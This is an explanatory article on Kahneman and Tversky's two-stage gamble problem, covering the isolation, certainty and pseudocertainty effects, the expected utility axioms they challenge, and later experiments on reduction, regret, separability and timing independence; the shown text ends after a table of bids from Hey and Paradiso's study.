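# Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage gamble: the isolation and pseudocertainty effects

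## The two-stage problem and what people chose

The two-stage gamble is a choice problem that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in *Prospect Theory* (1979), a paper on how people choose between risky options. The first draw decides whether a second gamble takes place. Multiplying the chances of the two draws turns the problem into a one-stage gamble. Under the standard theory of rational choice, people should answer both versions the same way, but most people gave them opposite answers.

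In the paper's Problem 10, a game has a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with no prize and a 25% chance of going on to a second stage. Players who reach the second stage get either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, but they must choose between these before the game starts. Later experimenters also let people choose after the first stage. Picking the 3,000 gives a 0.25 × 1 = 25% chance of winning 3,000, and picking the gamble gives a 0.25 × 0.80 = 20% chance of winning 4,000. Of 141 people, 78% picked the 3,000.

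In Problem 3, Kahneman and Tversky offered the second stage on its own, 3,000 for certain against an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of 95 respondents chose the certain 3,000. In Problem 4, they offered the multiplied-out version, a 25% chance of 3,000 against a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% of 95 respondents chose the chance of 4,000. So the answers to the two-stage gamble resemble those to Problem 3, where the chances of winning are four times as high, and not those to Problem 4, where the chances and prizes are the same as in the two-stage gamble. People chose as if they had ignored the first stage, which both options share.

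The respondents were students and university faculty who filled in anonymous questionnaires and won no money. The sums were in Israeli pounds, and the median family then took home about 3,000 a month, so the imagined stakes were large. Groups in Stockholm and Michigan showed essentially the same pattern on the problems they were given. Kahneman and Tversky conceded that hypothetical choices raise obvious doubts, but they defended the method on the assumption that people often know how they would act and have no special reason to hide it.

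### What expected utility theory requires

Expected utility theory gives each outcome a utility, a number that represents how much the person values it. A rational person multiplies the utility of each outcome in a gamble by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the gamble with the highest total. Utility need not rise in proportion to money. The 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 3,200 on average, but someone who values the fourth thousand much less than the first three can sensibly prefer the sure 3,000.

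Either majority answer is therefore fine by itself, and the conflict lies in giving both. Set the utility of winning nothing at zero and write u(3,000) for the utility of winning 3,000. Anyone who takes the sure money in Problem 3 must have

u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000), so u(3,000)/u(4,000) is above 4/5.

Anyone who takes the 20% chance of 4,000 in Problem 4 must have

0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), so u(3,000)/u(4,000) is below 0.20/0.25, which is 4/5 again.

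No set of utilities can make the ratio both greater and less than 4/5. Yet Kahneman and Tversky reported that more than half of the respondents violated expected utility theory in this pair of problems.

They broke the independence axiom, called the substitution axiom in the 1979 paper. It requires anyone who prefers B to A to also prefer a given chance of B to the same chance of A. Here B is the sure 3,000 and A is the 80% chance of 4,000. A 25% chance of B is a 25% chance of 3,000, and a 25% chance of A is a 20% chance of 4,000. Anyone who picks B in Problem 3 should therefore pick the 25% chance of 3,000 in Problem 4.

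This reasoning makes a second assumption, the reduction of compound lotteries, which is the rule that a two-stage gamble is worth the same as the one-stage gamble obtained by multiplying the probabilities. For example, the rule treats a 25% chance of an 80% chance of 4,000 as a plain 20% chance, even though the gamble has two draws. Someone who doubts this rule can still accept compound independence, a weaker form of independence that applies only to two-stage gambles. Under compound independence, adding the same first stage to two options leaves the preference between them unchanged.

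Compound independence and reduction together imply the full independence axiom. With the numbers of the 1979 problems, the proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose a person prefers 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. This is the majority answer to Problem 3.
2. By compound independence, the person also prefers a 25% chance of going on to the sure 3,000 to a 25% chance of going on to the gamble. This is the majority answer to Problem 10.
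3. By reduction, the first of these two-stage gambles is worth the same as a one-stage 25% chance of 3,000, and the second is worth the same as a one-stage 20% chance of 4,000.
4. The person must therefore prefer the 25% chance of 3,000 to the 20% chance of 4,000, which is the minority answer to Problem 4.

The same steps work for any two options and any shared first stage, provided that preferences are not circular. A person who accepts steps 1 and 2 but rejects step 4 must therefore have given up reduction at step 3. The majority answers fit this pattern. Adding the first stage moved the share choosing the 3,000 from 80% to 78%, so the answers barely departed from compound independence. Rewriting the two-stage gamble as a one-stage gamble lowered the share from 78% to 35%, although it should make no difference if reduction holds.

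These percentages describe groups, but the axioms concern individuals. Problem 10 was answered by 141 people and the other two problems by 95, and percentages can be similar even when many people switch in both directions. Better evidence came two years later.

### The 1981 experiment

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, repeated the three problems with students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia, using smaller prizes that some of them could actually win. The experimenters told the students that one in ten, picked at random in advance, would play for money. They then drew a ball from a bag in front of the students and paid the winners immediately.

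Given a choice between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45, 78% of 77 people took the sure $30. Another 85 people had the same two options but would reach them only if they got past a first stage with a 75% chance of ending the game, and 74% of them took the $30. In the one-stage gamble, the choice was between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% of 81 people took the $30 option. The critical utility ratio, now u(30)/u(45), is 4/5, as in the 1979 version. But the sure $30 gives up a sixth of the gamble's average value of $36, whereas the sure 3,000 in the 1979 version gave up only a sixteenth.

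The majority for the riskier option is somewhat shaky. It was chosen by 47 people, while 34 (42%) chose the safer option, and an evenly divided population would produce a split like that fairly often. But the drop from 74% to 42% in the share choosing the safer option is much too large to be due to chance.

In a note at the end of the article, Tversky and Kahneman gave the results for another 205 people, who answered all three problems in varying order and without payment. With no money at stake people took more risks. By the counts in the note, 54% chose the sure $30, 55% chose the $30 in the two-stage game and 24% chose the 25% chance of $30. Because the same people answered everything, the counts also show who switched:

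| | One-stage: 25% chance of $30 | One-stage: 20% chance of $45 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage: sure $30 if reached | 29 | 83 |
| Two-stage: 80% chance of $45 if reached | 21 | 72 |

Slightly more than half of these people changed their answer between two versions with identical chances and prizes. Of those who switched, 83 took the safe option in the two-stage version and the risky one in the one-stage version, while 21 did the reverse. If they had merely been wavering, the two groups should have been about the same size. By contrast, 156 of the 205 gave the same answer in the two-stage game and in the plain choice that offered a sure $30. The other 49 split 24 to 25, which is what wavering would produce.

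By the same counts, the effect was far from universal. The most common set of answers matched the majority choice on each problem (safe, safe, then risky in the one-stage version), but only 65 people, just under a third, gave it. Another 74 people were consistent throughout, with 52 always taking the risky option and 22 always taking the safe one.

The published accounts disagree about who answered the paid problems. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman wrote that each problem went to a different group, as they had in an earlier report, *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice* (1980). In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), they wrote that the same respondents had answered all three in order, but they repeated the earlier group sizes of 77, 81 and 85. The different sizes suggest separate groups, so the 1981 description is probably correct. This problem does not affect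 the unpaid group of 205.

### Certainty, isolation and pseudocertainty

Several named effects overlap in these results. The contrast between the sure $30 and the one-stage gamble shows the certainty effect, which is that cutting the chance of winning by a fixed factor reduces an option's appeal more when the win was certain than when it was only probable. For example, going from 100% to 25% reduces the appeal more than going from 80% to 20%, though both divide the chance by four. Tversky and Kahneman credited the discovery to the French economist Maurice Allais, who published his examples in 1953.

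The broader common ratio effect is the tendency to prefer the safer option at high probabilities and the riskier one when both probabilities are cut by the same factor. *Temptation* (2024), a paper on the appeal of certain and immediate rewards, treats the certainty effect as the special case in which one option is certain. Kahneman and Tversky found the common ratio effect in a pair of problems where neither option was certain. Of 66 people, 86% preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000, but 73% preferred a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000.

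Economists still dispute how to measure the common ratio effect, because people do not always choose the same way twice. Suppose each person follows expected utility but adds a random error to every valuation. Scaling down the chances shrinks the difference in utility between the options but not the error, so choices move towards an even split. That alone can look like a common ratio effect. In 2024 McGranaghan and colleagues asked people to value gambles rather than choose between them, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations have their own biases. They count the effect only where the majority changes sides, because random errors of this kind can pull a majority towards one half but not past it. By that stricter test, 41% of 143 experiments show the common ratio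 effect and 7% show its reverse.

The drop from 80% to 35% between Problems 3 and 4 crosses 50%. The objection that random error explains the answers is even weaker for the two-stage gamble. Someone who multiplies out the probabilities faces the same difference in utility in Problem 10 as in Problem 4, so random error gives no reason to expect different answers to the two problems.

In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky called the two-stage result the isolation effect. People ignore what the options share and compare only what differs. There is often more than one way to separate the shared parts of a problem from the distinct ones, so preferences can depend on how people do it. The shared part can also be a fixed sum, such as the imaginary bonus Kahneman and Tversky used in another pair of problems. With a bonus of 1,000 and a choice between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more, 84%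 of 70 people took the sure amount. With a bonus of 2,000 and a choice between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000, 69% of 68 people took the gamble, although the final sums are the same in both problems.

The pseudocertainty effect, named in the 1981 article, is the narrower tendency to treat an outcome as certain when it is certain only if an earlier stage is passed. The bonus problems do not involve it, since the sure 500 in them is actually certain. In the two-stage game, people have only a 25% chance of winning the $30, yet they weigh it as if it were certain.

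The first stage can also be a fact that nobody knows yet. In the report version of Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 article, 72 physicians chose between treatments for a tumour. One treatment gave 18 years of normal life for certain, and the other gave an 80% chance of 30 years and a 20% chance of imminent death. The certain 18 years was chosen by 65% of the physicians. When the choice was between a 25% chance of 18 years and a 20% chance of 30 years, only 32% chose the 18 years. In a third case, there was a 25% chance that the tumour was treatable, and the original two treatments applied if it was. This time 68% chose the 18 years, although the overall chances were again 25% and 20%.

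The two descriptions of the gamble differ in one respect, as Kahneman and Tversky pointed out. In the two-stage game, both options depend on the same first draw, so a player who misses the 3,000 would have missed the 4,000 too. In the one-stage version, the two chances are independent. But the probability of every final outcome is the same in both versions, and in expected utility theory only those probabilities and the values of the outcomes should matter.

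Tversky and Kahneman regarded pseudocertainty as a more serious departure from rational choice than the certainty effect. Pseudocertainty involves one gamble described in two ways, so it conflicts with invariance, the principle that two descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same choice. The certainty effect involves two different gambles, and a theorist can accommodate it by weakening independence.

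## Why people answer as if the first stage were absent

Kahneman and Tversky explained the isolation effect with prospect theory, the account of risky choice in their 1979 paper. In this theory, people first edit a problem into a simpler form and then evaluate the result. One way they edit is cancellation, which means discarding what the options share. In the two-stage game, both options share the first draw, so people discard it and compare a sure 3,000 with an 80% chance of 4,000.

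Whether people cancel a shared event depends on the wording. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman proposed two conditions. The event must give the same outcome whatever the person chooses, and the stated probabilities of the other outcomes must apply only if the event does not happen. The two-stage game meets both conditions, because a player who fails the first draw gets nothing either way and the 80% applies only to players who pass it. The one-stage gamble is described by its overall chances, 25% and 20%, so it does not meet the second condition.

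### Decision weights

In prospect theory, people multiply the subjective value of a prize by a decision weight, which rises with the probability but does not equal it. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated values and weights from the choices of 25 graduate students. For gains, the median estimates give

v(x) = x^0.88

w(p) = p^0.61 / [p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61]^(1/0.61)

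where v is the value of a prize and w is the weight of a probability. A certain prize has a weight of 1 and an 80% chance has a weight of 0.61, so going from certainty to 80% costs an option 39% of its value. The weights of 25% and 20% are 0.29 and 0.26, so the same proportional cut costs only about 10% there.

If the value of 4,000 is set at 1, the value of 3,000 is 0.75^0.88, or about 0.78. The options then compare as follows:

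| | Option with 3,000 | Option with 4,000 | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 3 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 3,000 |
| Problem 4 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 4,000 |
| Problem 10, multiplied out | 0.23 | 0.26 | 4,000 |
| Problem 10, first stage cancelled | 0.78 | 0.61 | 3,000 |

The weights alone explain Problems 3 and 4. The ratio of the weights is 0.61 in Problem 3 and 0.90 in Problem 4, so anyone who values 3,000 at a fraction of 4,000 between those two ratios will switch from 3,000 in Problem 3 to 4,000 in Problem 4. The prizes of the 1981 experiment also fit, since the value ratio of $30 to $45 is about 0.70. But the weights cannot explain the preference for 3,000 in Problem 10, because a person who multiplies out the chances gets the numbers of Problem 4 and should take the chance of 4,000. To get the numbers of Problem 3, a person has to cancel the first stage.

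The weights also rest on firmer evidence than cancellation does. Tversky and Kahneman measured the weights, but they acknowledged in 1992 that nobody had a formal theory of how people represent a problem before evaluating it. If the answers to Problem 10 were the only evidence for cancellation, the concept would describe those answers but do little to explain them.

### Other evidence for cancellation

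Some of the support comes from problems where people fail to combine two simple choices. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices at once. In one, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000. In the other, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular options give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular ones give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is plainly better. Yet 73% chose the worse pair and 3% the better one. When another 86 people saw the totals, all chose the better pair. These problems have no shared first stage, but they show that people often consider choices separately when they are presented separately.

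The tumour problem is closer to the two-stage game, because the physicians had to choose before knowing whether the tumour was treatable. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* reports essentially the same pattern among 180 college students.

In a problem about an epidemic, Tversky and Kahneman replaced gains with losses. Most people preferred an 80% chance of losing 100 lives to a sure loss of 75, but they preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. In another version, lives were at risk only if a particular virus carried the disease, which had a probability of 10%. If it did, the choice was between a sure loss of 75 lives and an 80% chance of losing 100. The overall chances were again 10% and 8%, but most people chose the gamble, as they had when the 75 deaths were certain. Conditional wording therefore does not always make people more cautious. Tversky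 and Kahneman did not report what percentage of people chose each option in these problems.

They also described an unpublished study by the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein about a hypothetical vaccine that cut the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine less when told it worked in half of all cases than when told it worked fully against one of two equally likely virus strains with identical symptoms. The vaccine does nothing against the other strain, but someone who ignores that strain sees complete protection.

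The payment method of the 1981 experiment was a further, unintended test. Only one student in ten played for money, so every problem had an extra first stage with a 90% chance of no payment. A student who multiplied all the probabilities would have treated the "sure" $30 as a 10% chance of $30 and the alternative as an 8% chance of $45. Yet 78% took the $30, far more than the 42% who took it when the stated chances were 25% and 20%. Most students apparently ignored the payment lottery too. Many experimenters rely on this habit when they pay people for one randomly chosen task. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2013), in *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, point out that this method causes no distortion if people treat each choice in isolation.

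### The regret objection

People might choose the $30 in the two-stage game to avoid regret, even if they remember the first stage. If they take the 80% chance of $45, reach the second stage and lose, they know that the other option would have paid $30. They cannot be sure of this after losing the one-stage gamble. The economists David Bell, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed theories of choice based on regret in 1982.

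Tversky and Kahneman replied in 1986 with a version in which the winning events were nested, so that the opportunities for regret were the same in every problem. For example, tickets 1 to 25 could win the $30 and tickets 1 to 20 the $45. Anyone who chose the $45 and drew ticket 23 would know they had missed the $30. Tversky and Kahneman reported that the certainty and pseudocertainty effects were as strong as before, though they gave no figures. They did not deny that regret matters in other decisions.

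Their 1992 paper added a test with 156 money managers, whose imaginary payments depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones share index. If the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, both options paid $25,000 in one problem and nothing in the other. In regret theory, changing a payment that both options share should not affect the choice. But 53% of the managers took the safer option when the shared payment was $25,000 and the riskier one when it was nothing.

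This result also suggests that people don't always cancel an event in which both options pay the same. If the managers had cancelled it, the two problems would have looked identical to them. Tversky and Kahneman's condition about the stated probabilities therefore matters.

### Preferences without reduction

The economist Uzi Segal offered an explanation that doesn't require people to overlook anything. Schmidt and Seidl (2014) note in *Reconsidering the common ratio effect* that he introduced compound independence in 1990. On this view, people satisfy compound independence but not reduction, so they treat a two-stage gamble and its one-stage version as different gambles and may value them differently even if they know that the overall chances are equal.

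Such a person can work backwards, first replacing the second-stage gamble with the sure sum that is worth as much to them. By the 1992 estimates, an 80% chance of 4,000 is worth about 2,270. Problem 10 then becomes a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 25% chance of 2,270, and anyone who prefers more money takes the 3,000. Problem 4 has no second stage to replace, and by the same estimates the person prefers the 20% chance of 4,000.

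Cancellation and Segal's account therefore predict the same choice in Problem 10, so the prices people put on single gambles are better evidence for deciding between them. By the 1992 estimates, a plain 20% chance of 4,000 is worth about as much as a sure 870. Someone who works backwards values the two-stage version at about 560. A drop of about 15%, to below about 740, would be enough to make the 25% chance of 3,000 more attractive.

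Experiments find that few people reduce a two-stage gamble to a single stage. Abdellaoui and colleagues asked 115 students in France to value a simple gamble and three two-stage gambles, each with an overall 50% chance of winning 50 euros. Only 17 gave all four the same value. In an earlier experiment by Yoram Halevy (2007), 23 of 142 people did so. Weak arithmetic is probably not the reason, because 11 of the 75 French students at an elite engineering school reduced the gambles, compared with 6 of the 40 from other fields.

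These counts probably exaggerate the failure, since a difference of one euro was enough to count as not reducing. People are not that consistent even when they value the same gamble twice. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, the values people gave to the same gambles in different sessions had an average correlation of only 0.55.

The average differences in value are also modest. Abdellaoui and colleagues had another 94 students value gambles with different chances of winning. At a 1-in-12 chance, the students valued a gamble with two uncertain stages at 9.25 euros on average and the simple gamble at 9.91. At an 11-in-12 chance, the averages were 34.72 and 37.74 euros. Those are drops of 7% and 8%, about half the drop needed to explain the answers to Problem 10, and the drop at the low chance was not statistically significant. The comparison is rough because the gambles were built differently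 from the one in Problem 10, but it suggests that a general dislike of two-stage gambles is too weak to explain Kahneman and Tversky's result.

### Listing the zero outcome twice

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum attributes these answers to a simpler feature of the wording, the number of times a description lists the same outcome. An 80% chance of nothing can be split into a 5% chance of nothing and a 75% chance of nothing, which makes no difference in expected utility theory or in the 1992 version of prospect theory. In Birnbaum's models, however, the listed outcomes share a fixed amount of attention. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the shares are proportional to the square roots of the probabilities. The prize in a 20% chance of 4,000 then gets 33% of the attention if the description lists the zero once, and 29% if it splits the zero into 5% and 75%.

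Tversky and Kahneman had found a strong effect of this kind in 1986. They described two lotteries by the colours of marbles in a box, and one lottery paid at least as much as the other for every colour. All 88 people chose the better lottery. They then merged colours that paid the same amount within a lottery, and 58% of a different group of 124 people chose the worse one. They argued that merging hid the better lottery's advantage. But merging also left the worse lottery with two winning entries and one losing entry, while the better lottery had one winning entry and two losing ones.

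The two-stage game's description of the riskier option also mentions winning nothing twice, once for each draw, while the one-stage description mentions it only once. People might avoid the riskier option because of this repetition, and not because they ignore the first stage.

Schmidt and Seidl tested this in 2013 with 162 undergraduates in Kiel, using Kahneman and Tversky's prizes divided by a thousand and paid in euros. Each student answered one version, and draws of numbered marbles decided everyone's payment.

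| Version | Description of the 4-euro option | Chose the 3-euro option |
|---|---|---|
| Basic choice | 1–80 pay 4 euros, 81–100 pay nothing | 20 of 41 (49%) |
| One-stage, zero listed once | 1–20 pay 4 euros, 21–100 pay nothing | 11 of 41 (27%) |
| One-stage, zero listed twice | 1–20 pay 4 euros, 21–25 pay nothing, 26–100 pay nothing | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Two-stage | First draw: 1–75 end the game with nothing. Second draw: 1–80 pay 4 euros, 81–100 pay nothing | 20 of 40 (50%) |

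People gave almost the same answers to the two-stage game and the basic choice, but different answers to the ordinary one-stage gamble, which fits the isolation effect well. But listing the zero twice produced most of the same change without any first stage to ignore. Schmidt and Seidl concluded that people do reduce two-stage gambles and that the common ratio effect comes from merging the zeros. If they are right, Segal's account is wrong about reduction, and Kahneman and Tversky's is unnecessary.

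But cancellation can also explain the split version. In that version, marbles 26 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and both descriptions list them on a separate line. A student who crosses out the matching lines is left with the basic choice, in which 25 marbles all pay 3 euros under one option and 20 of them pay 4 euros under the other. Splitting the riskier option's zero at marble 60 instead would distinguish the two explanations, because that option would still list zero twice but the two descriptions would have no matching lines.

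The groups are also too small to support a firm conclusion. The difference between 45% and 27% is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test (p = 0.043) but not in the usual two-sided test (p = 0.087). The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 40 percentage points. Reliably detecting a difference of 18 points would take over 100 people per group. The near match between 49% and 50% doesn't establish that the two versions are equivalent either, because the data are also compatible with a true gap of 20 points in either direction.

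The experiment is more useful against the regret objection. In the one-stage versions, a single marble determined the outcome of both options, so a student who chose the 4 euros and saw marble 23 knew that the other option would have paid. The chance of this was 5%, the same as in the two-stage game. The shares choosing the 3 euros still differed, at 27% and 50% (p = 0.029).

### Larger samples and random error

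A much larger study confirms that the description matters. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues, 2020) put most of the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with imaginary sums adjusted to local incomes. The difference between the two-stage game and the one-stage gamble appeared in every country, though most effects in the study were smaller than in 1979. Among the quarter of participants recruited through a paid online platform, the majority in the two-stage game leaned towards the riskier option. The shift between the two versions is therefore more dependable than the majority for the safer option. The study does little to separate the explanations, because its wording encouraged people to think only about the second stage. It asked what they would choose "in the second level" and called the safer option a "100% guarantee".

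Random error remains a challenge to the explanation based on decision weights. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2023) reports that, by the usual test, 59% of 143 experimental designs show the common ratio effect, 30% show no effect and 10% show the reverse. But in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues argue that such results reveal little about underlying preferences without strong assumptions about error.

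Under prospect theory, a switch also depends on the prizes. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person who follows the theory and found a switch in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. In all 383, the sure sum was between 80% and 120% of the gamble's average value. The sure sums used in 1979 and 1981 both fall within that range. Failing to find a switch when the sure sum is well outside it would not count against prospect theory.

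People could still be cancelling the first stage even if the decision weights turned out to be wrong. Someone who follows expected utility theory with random errors but ignores the first stage sees a larger difference in expected utility between the options than in the one-stage gamble, where the chances of winning are smaller. Errors would therefore reverse their preference less often. This would produce a gap between the two versions without any decision weights, but not the opposite majorities of 1979 and 1981, which require the weights or something with the same effect.

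It is unclear what that might be. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) measured preferences over a wide range of prizes and probabilities and found regularities that no prominent model explains. They propose a new model based on "upside potential". On their evidence, the 1992 weights may fit Problems 3 and 4 without describing how people treat probabilities in general.

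## Whether it matters if people choose before or after the first draw

Kahneman and Tversky made people commit to a choice before the first draw. Someone who chooses only after surviving that draw faces the same chances and prizes but might choose differently. Economists study this with decision trees, which are diagrams that show choices and draws in the order they happen. A square marks a choice, a circle marks a draw, and every branch ends in a prize.

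### The trees and the principles

With the 1979 prizes, there are four trees to compare:

| Tree | Order of events | What the person chooses between |
|---|---|---|
| Basic choice | Choice, then draw | 3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of 4,000 |
| Choosing after | First draw (25% survive), then choice, then second draw | The same two options, for survivors only |
| Committing first | Choice, then first draw (25% survive), then second draw | The same two options, which count only for survivors |
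| One-stage gamble | Choice, then a single draw | A 25% chance of 3,000, or a 20% chance of 4,000 |

Separability is the principle that what a person chooses at a given point should not depend on how they got there or on what can no longer happen. A player who gets past the first draw faces exactly the basic choice, so separability requires the same answer in the first two trees. Timing independence is the principle that people should choose the same option whether they commit before the first draw or choose after it, so it requires the same answer in the second and third trees. Reduction requires the same answer in the third and fourth trees.

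Together these three principles imply independence:

1. Suppose a person takes the sure 3,000 in the basic choice.
2. By separability, the person also takes it after surviving the first draw.
3. By timing independence, the person also commits to it before the first draw.
4. By reduction, the person prefers a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000.

Someone who shows the common ratio effect accepts step 1 but rejects step 4, so they must break at least one of the three principles connecting those steps. The economist Robin Cubitt set out principles of this kind in 1996, and *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* follows Cubitt in examining how much of expected utility theory they can support.

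Steps 2 and 3 together make up compound independence, which the 1979 answers barely violated. Kahneman and Tversky never tested the second tree, so their respondents may have satisfied both separability and timing independence, or may have violated both in opposite directions.

### The 1998 experiment

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) tested the steps separately in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*. Each person faced a single task for real money, and different groups faced different decision trees. The options were £10 for certain or an 80% chance of £16. People who committed before the first draw took more risk than people who chose after getting through it, so timing independence failed.

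Schmidt and Seidl report that in the 1998 experiment, 38% of people chose the risky option in the basic choice, 48% in the one-stage gamble and 66% when they committed before the first draw of the two-stage gamble. The corresponding figures in 1979 were 20%, 65% and 22%. The results for the two-stage gamble therefore conflict. Contrary to the isolation effect, people who committed first in 1998 chose the risky option much more often than those given the basic choice, and more often even than those given the one-stage gamble.

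It is unclear how firm the 1998 contrast is, because a second account of it differs. Hopfensitz and van Winden (2008) report in *Dynamic Choice, Independence and Emotions* that neither two-stage version differed significantly from the basic choice in 1998, and that only the difference between the two versions was significant. That is hard to reconcile with 38% and 66%, since a 28-point gap would normally be significant with about 25 people in each group. In both accounts, timing independence failed.

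The most obvious difference from 1979 is that the 1998 experiment paid real money. Real stakes might make people work out their overall chances, but that would move their answers towards the 48% of the one-stage gamble, not past it. Real payment also did not remove the isolation effect in Schmidt and Seidl's Kiel experiment.

The prizes also differed. The sure £10 was 22% less than the gamble's average value of £12.80, compared with about 6% less in 1979, which makes the risky option more tempting. But everyone in the 1998 experiment saw the same prizes, so this cannot by itself explain why one group took more risk than another. It could matter only in combination with something else, for example if committing early makes people more willing to take risks and the prizes leave many of them nearly indifferent between the options. In Kiel the sure €3 was only 6% less than the gamble's average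 value, so that possibility remains open.

An effect of wording is harder to rule out, although the isolation effect appeared in Kiel even when each option described both draws. Schmidt and Seidl could not explain the risky choices of 1998.

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden suggested two reasons of their own. Commitment may tempt people into riskier decisions, or surviving the first draw may change their preferences in a way they don't foresee. On the second view, a person who commits to the gamble prefers it at the time, but would take the sure money if asked again after surviving the draw.

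### A test with investments

Hopfensitz and van Winden gave students in Amsterdam 15 euros each to divide between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project returned the money invested in it, while the risky project had a one-in-two chance of paying two and a half times the investment and otherwise paid nothing. Some students also faced a one-in-three chance of losing everything, however they had divided the money.

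| When the shared risk was settled | Students | Average share invested in the risky project |
|---|---|---|
| No shared risk | 37 | 52% |
| Before the investment decision | 48 | 61% |
| After the decision, before the project's outcome | 39 | 66% |
| After the project's outcome | 42 | 62% |

Students who committed before the shared risk was resolved invested more than those who faced no such risk (p = 0.011), so the isolation effect failed in the same direction as in 1998. But the difference between committing before and choosing after was small and not significant (p = 0.247), which is consistent with timing independence. The students could also divide their money as they liked, and a weak influence of the shared risk is easier to detect in an amount people can vary than in a choice between two options.

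The experiment also casts doubt on one explanation of the 1998 result, that survivors feel lucky and become cautious to protect their good mood. Hopfensitz and van Winden asked students about their emotions and found that survivors were no happier than anyone else and that happiness did not predict how much people invested.

Plans and later choices also diverge outside the laboratory. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues used brokerage records and experiments to compare people's initial plans with what they later did. People planned to keep taking risks after gains and to stop after losses, but then cashed in gains early and kept taking risks after losses. More people accepted a risk when they could commit to their plan, which resembles the greater risk-taking seen in 1998. The resemblance is loose, though, because a player who survives the first draw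 of the two-stage game has no loss to recover.

### Whether survivors ignore the past

The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that people who violate independence will also violate separability. On this account, someone who survives the first draw still evaluates each option by the chances it had at the start, so a person with the majority preference in Problem 4 takes the gamble. Research on mood suggests the opposite, since people who feel they have been lucky may prefer not to take another risk.

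*Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010) tested both predictions with 377 people in Nottingham, each of whom faced one task for real money. The choice was between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. One group chose straight away. A second group first had to pick one of eight squares on a screen, six of which ended the task with nothing. A third group had to pick six different squares from eight, of which only one was a losing square. The chance of surviving all six picks is 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/4, the same as for the second group. But surviving six times should feel luckier than surviving once.

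| Earlier risks | Took part | Reached the choice | Took the risky option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 48 | 27 (56%) |
| One | 162 | 50 | 24 (48%) |
| Six | 167 | 46 | 24 (52%) |

The differences are no larger than chance would produce, so the experiment did not reject separability. Machina's account predicts more risk-taking among survivors, but they took slightly less risk. The mood account predicts the least risk-taking after six risks, but there was less after one risk than after six.

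This result is informative because the participants did not simply follow expected utility theory. In hypothetical questions afterwards, 53% preferred an 80% chance of £12 to a sure £8, but 88% preferred a 4% chance of £12 to a 5% chance of £8. A second pair of questions gave almost the same shift, from 54% to 88%. Over half of the participants broke independence in the direction of the common ratio effect and never in the opposite direction.

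With only 144 real choices, a small effect could have gone unnoticed. But the data are compatible with an increase in risk-taking among survivors of at most about 11 percentage points, well below the shift of about 35 points in the hypothetical questions. The reasons people gave also suggest that any effect was small, since only 4 of the 144 mentioned anything that had happened before their choice.

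If these people satisfied separability and still showed the common ratio effect, they must have violated timing independence or reduction. The experiment does not show which, because nobody in it chose before the first draw.

In all of these tasks, losing the first draw paid nothing. Ruiz Martos (2017), in *Individual Dynamic Choice Behaviour and the Common Consequence Effect*, varied what people would have received if the earlier draw had gone the other way. Separability and dynamic consistency (the principle that people should carry out their own plans) both failed, depending on the forgone prize, while reduction held. People may find it easier to forget the other outcome when it would have paid nothing.

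Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) studied a parallel case, gambles whose probabilities are partly unknown, in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*. People chose both before and after receiving a signal about an urn of coloured balls. Most people who disliked unknown probabilities violated dynamic consistency, consequentialism or both. They were more likely to satisfy consequentialism, which is closely related to separability, than dynamic consistency.

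### Bids and repeated choices

Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, asked 40 students in York how much they would pay to play three versions of a gamble. In the first, the students chose after the first draw. In the second, they committed to a choice before it, and the third had only one stage. Each version was presented with three sets of prizes. A counter on the screen rose from zero, and the students pressed a key when it reached the most they would pay. For one version drawn at random, the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid and played.

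| Chances available | Average bid, choosing after | Average bid, committing first | Average bid, one-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of £4, or 24% of £12 | £4.51 | £2.42 | £3.92 |
| 60% of £4, or 48% of £7 | £3.30 | £1.93 | £3.24 |
| 30% of £4, or 6% of £40 | £7.77 | £4.06 | £6.99 |

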